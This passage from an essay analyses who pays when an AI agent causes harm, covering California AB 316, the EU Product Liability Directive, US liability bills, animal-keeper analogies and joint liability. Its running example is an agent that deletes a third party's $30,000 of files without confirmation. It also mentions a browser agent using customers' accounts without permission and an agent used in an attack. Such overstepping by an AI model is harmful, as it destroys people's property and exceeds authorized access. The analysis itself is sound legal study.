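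This is a good rule for two companies whose systems trade with each other all day, because each can test its software and limit what it may spend, but it is riskier for consumers. Deciding who "uses" a system can also raise the question of control again, since a travel company and a traveller may both be using the same booking assistant. The model law is binding only in countries that enact it, and it doesn't prevent Nadia from claiming her money back from the deployer under another law.

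Attributing a purchase to a user also does not show that the AI agent was allowed to make it that way. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had used customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the trial court rejected the argument that a user's permission to enter the site necessarily extends to the agent. The developer has appealed, and the court's order against the agent is on hold.

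### An excuse that defendants may not use

California's AB 316 applies after harm has occurred. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. It covers far more than AI agents, since Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

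Defendants may still raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. The deployer of Nadia's agent could argue that Nadia had connected Tom's folder, or that the developer had not passed on its test results, but not that the software deleted the files by itself.

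The forbidden excuse is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A developer may not argue that its model acted autonomously, but it may argue that it could not have foreseen what the model would do, and the main reason will often be the model's autonomy. A court will probably have to separate the two arguments by asking what the developer knew and could have tested. The developer in this case would have trouble arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable, since it had already seen the same one.

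AB 316 also creates no new duty to compensate anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's usual rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Tom must still prove that Nadia, the deployer or the developer was careless. If he can't, he bears the $30,000 loss himself. If he proves that all of them were careless, the statute has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

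AB 316 may be most useful for its effect on how jurors assign blame, since participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments put so much of the blame on the software. If jurors could assign the software a share, victims would lose that part of their compensation. AB 316 allows evidence about the fault of other people and entities, but a program would be hard to count as either when the same section rules out blaming it.

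### The manufacturer's control in European law

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but the person must still prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. As of early December 2026, therefore, no court has applied it to AI agents.

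If Nadia, Tom and the agent were in the EU and the agent came onto the market after that date, Tom could use the directive, because it covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. He would have to show that the agent lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the missing confirmation screen is good evidence of that. A court may presume a defect if the deployer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is at least likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The deployer counts as the manufacturer of the finished product and would owe the $30,000. The developer would also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the whole product defective.

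Nadia would owe nothing under the directive, because it makes businesses in the supply chain liable, not users. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the $30,000 had been the price of unwanted storage, or of a sponsorship like the one at Davos, nobody would owe it under these rules.

Control matters most in deciding when a manufacturer's responsibility ends. A company that makes a kettle is normally judged by the state of the kettle when it went on sale. Under the directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of a product afterwards also answers for defects that arise later from its software updates, or from a failure to supply the updates needed for safety. The directive defines the "manufacturer's control" to include three situations:

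- the manufacturer adds or connects a component, or authorises somebody else to do so;
- it modifies the product, or consents to another person's modification;
- it is able to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

The last item is a power that counts even if it is never used, just as a bakery owner who gives no instructions can still be an employer. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can nearly always update it, so it can rarely claim that the product has left its control. If another business substantially modifies the agent without the manufacturer's authority, that business becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. A court may then have to decide whether a deployer that rewrote the system instructions and added new tools had substantially modified the product or only configured it, and whether the developer had authorized the changes. These questions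 are narrower than who controlled the deletion, but their answers could still be hard to predict.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and about renewed calls for legislation. One gap is purely financial loss, for which victims still have to rely on contract law or each country's ordinary law on fault.

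### American proposals to make developers pay

American product liability law may need only modest changes to cover AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI agents resemble traditional products more than most scholars assume. He also argues that uncertain causation is a familiar problem from medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. American courts usually find a design defective only if a safer design was reasonable, which requires much of the same weighing as a negligence case. For a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, the maker is liable however careful it was. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

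That would help Tom if poor training examples had taught the model to treat other people's files as rubbish. The comparison with a cracked bottle is imperfect, because a cracked bottle differs from the thousands of good ones the factory made, while every copy of the model has the same training. A court might need to decide what data the developer had intended to use before it could say that the result departed from the plan.

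The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay what the developer would have owed.

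This arrangement gives Tom somebody to sue even if the developer has gone bankrupt. It is less clear who pays if everyone is solvent. The company that sold Nadia's agent is a deployer because it operated the agent, but it might also be a developer because it designed the product around the model. The bill replaces the question of who controlled the deletion with that of who designed or modified the product, and a company that both designed and operated a product has reason to dispute which role it had.

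The SAFE AI Act would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the Act on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service reports that they released a draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as a minimum that states could exceed.

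The developer would probably owe Tom the $30,000 if its model was advanced enough, because Tom is a third party and neither Nadia nor the companies intended the deletion. Tom would not have to argue about the confirmation screen, but the developer would bear the whole loss even though, on the assumed facts, the deployer was more responsible. If the developer could not recover the deployer's share, deployers would have less reason to add confirmation screens. The parties could also dispute the meaning of "unintended". If Nadia had told the agent to delete everything it did not recognise, the developer would say that she had asked for the deletion.

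Other proposals differ in whom they cover. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) reports that a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would exempt deployers and users and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which would not include the harm to Tom's photographs.

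A developer that publishes its AI model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can no longer update or withdraw the copies that other people download. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would still hold the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from those copies for five years. A developer could not then avoid liability by giving up control. But it might have to pay for harm caused by changes it could neither see nor stop, and this could discourage some developers from publishing weights at all.

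### Treating AI agents like animals

Lawyers have often compared robots to dogs and horses because animals also act without their owners' instructions and have no money. Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins, in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013), proposed making the owners of autonomous cars strictly liable for accidents, as many American states do with the owners of dogs that bite. The victim would not have to prove that the owner was careless or explain why the car acted as it did.

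To apply the rule, a court must identify the animal's keeper, and legal systems define that person differently. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, a keeper is generally anyone who owns or possesses the animal. France makes the owner liable, or whoever is using the animal at the time. If the neighbour was walking the dog when it bit the jogger, both neighbour and owner could be keepers in England, but the neighbour might well be the only one liable in France. Courts therefore still have to ask who was in charge of the dog.

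The user of an AI agent resembles the person holding a dog's lead, and the deployer resembles an owner who trained the dog and can call it back. If Nadia is the keeper, she owes Tom $30,000 for a vague request. She may also lack insurance for this, although many household policies cover dog bites. If the deployer is the keeper, it can spread the cost over its customers.

Some animal rules also depend on what the keeper knew. Under the traditional American rule, the owner of an ordinary pet is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous. Applied to software, this rule weighs against holding users liable, because they usually know less about an agent's dangers than the companies behind it. Nadia may see her agent make only one serious mistake, while the deployer receives complaints from thousands of customers and the developer has its test results. The comparison with animals also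 fails for software updates, which can change every copy of an agent overnight, because a breeder has no such control over the temperament of the dogs it has sold.

### Joint liability with contribution

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party. A party that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through contribution. The factors still matter for setting each party's share, but only after the victim has been paid.

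Suppose a court holds Nadia, the deployer and the developer all liable to Tom. He collects $30,000 from the deployer, which can then claim $6,000 from Nadia and $9,000 from the developer. If Nadia has no money, the deployer may have to bear her $6,000. Some legal systems instead spread an unpaid share over the remaining parties in proportion to their responsibility. The deployer would then bear $18,750 in total and the developer $11,250. If each party owed only its own share, Tom would not recover the $6,000.

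Joint liability can make a party with a small share of the fault pay most of the damages. In a case that reached the Florida Supreme Court in 1987, a woman was injured on a go-kart-style ride at Walt Disney World when her fiancé's car hit hers. The jury found her 14% at fault, the fiancé 85% and Disney 1%. Disney had to pay 86% of her damages. Florida later abolished joint liability for most such cases, so Tesla owed compensation only for its 33% share in *Benavides*. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, which would include Tom's recovery bill, but not for harm such as pain and distress.

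The victim still has to show that each defendant is liable at all, and control can again become an all-or-nothing question at that stage. If a developer persuades the court that it owed Tom no duty, its share of the factors never matters. English law then divides the bill among the liable defendants according to what is just and equitable, given each one's responsibility for the damage. A judge who applies this rule to an AI agent will probably consider permissions, warnings and the power to stop the deletion, as under a factor test. A mistake does less harm than it would under that test, because moving 10% of the responsibility from the deployer to the developer changes who bears $3,000 but leaves Tom fully paid.

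Contracts can undo the division. If the deployer's terms make Nadia cover any claim against it, she might owe the deployer the full $30,000 after it pays Tom, subject to consumer law. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. According to Leake & Andersson, the AI LEAD Act would also prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability to deployers by contract. The division can also fail when a claim is small, because a deployer won't spend $20,000 on lawyers to recover $9,000 from a developer. The party that Tom sues first may then end up bearing most of the loss.

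Joint liability works best with a clear rule about who is liable. The EU directive combines the two. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover everything from one of them, which can then seek recourse from the others. This is probably better for ordinary victims than a pure factor test, because the companies argue about control among themselves. It also suits common and fairly similar mistakes, for which Kaplow's argument supports precise rules.

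### When nobody can identify the controller

Most of these rules assume that Tom knows whom to sue. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers crimes in which that may not be true. An anonymous user might give an AI agent a task, and the agent might hire people through an online labour platform to do parts of it. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an AI agent asked for somebody to meet a man at a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. A worker could just as easily deliver a stolen key without knowing what it was for.

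Krook describes the result as a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines that their makers can neither control nor predict. The argument is strongest in criminal law, which often requires a guilty mind. It is weaker for compensation, because a product liability claim against a known company does not require the company to have predicted the harm, although strict liability does not establish who set the task.

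Krook proposes, among other things, holding users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks. This has no effect on users until someone finds them. It could also be unfair to workers, since a courier may be the only human the police can identify and may know less about the plan than anyone else. Such a worker could easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over.

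Courts have a better answer when they know that one of a few people caused the harm but not which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. By similar reasoning, if two companies' AI agents had access to Tom's drive, both companies had been careless and neither had kept a log, a court could hold both liable for the $30,000. The court would not have to decide which company was in control, but all the likely culprits would have to be in court.

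When nobody can identify an AI agent's operator, a rule can make someone else responsible for doing so. Under the EU directive, a distributor that cannot identify its own supplier or a responsible business in the Union within a month of the victim's request may be liable as if it were the manufacturer. A similar rule could require a hosting company to name the customer running an agent or pay the claim. This would give hosts a reason to check who their customers are, but it would also reduce anonymity for people doing nothing wrong. The rule would not reach an operator who ran the agent on a private virtual machine, as the one behind the attack on Shambaugh did, unless another company had supplied the accounts or models and could trace the operator.

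The last resort is a fund like Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers pay for and which compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when no liable business can be found or has the money to pay. If untraceable AI agents caused 100 losses like Tom's in a year, a fund would need $3 million, or 30 cents from each of ten million subscribers, plus its running costs. Tom would get his $30,000 without proving who had control. The person who ran the agent would pay nothing, and the fund would need a way to detect people who had deleted their own files and blamed an unknown agent.
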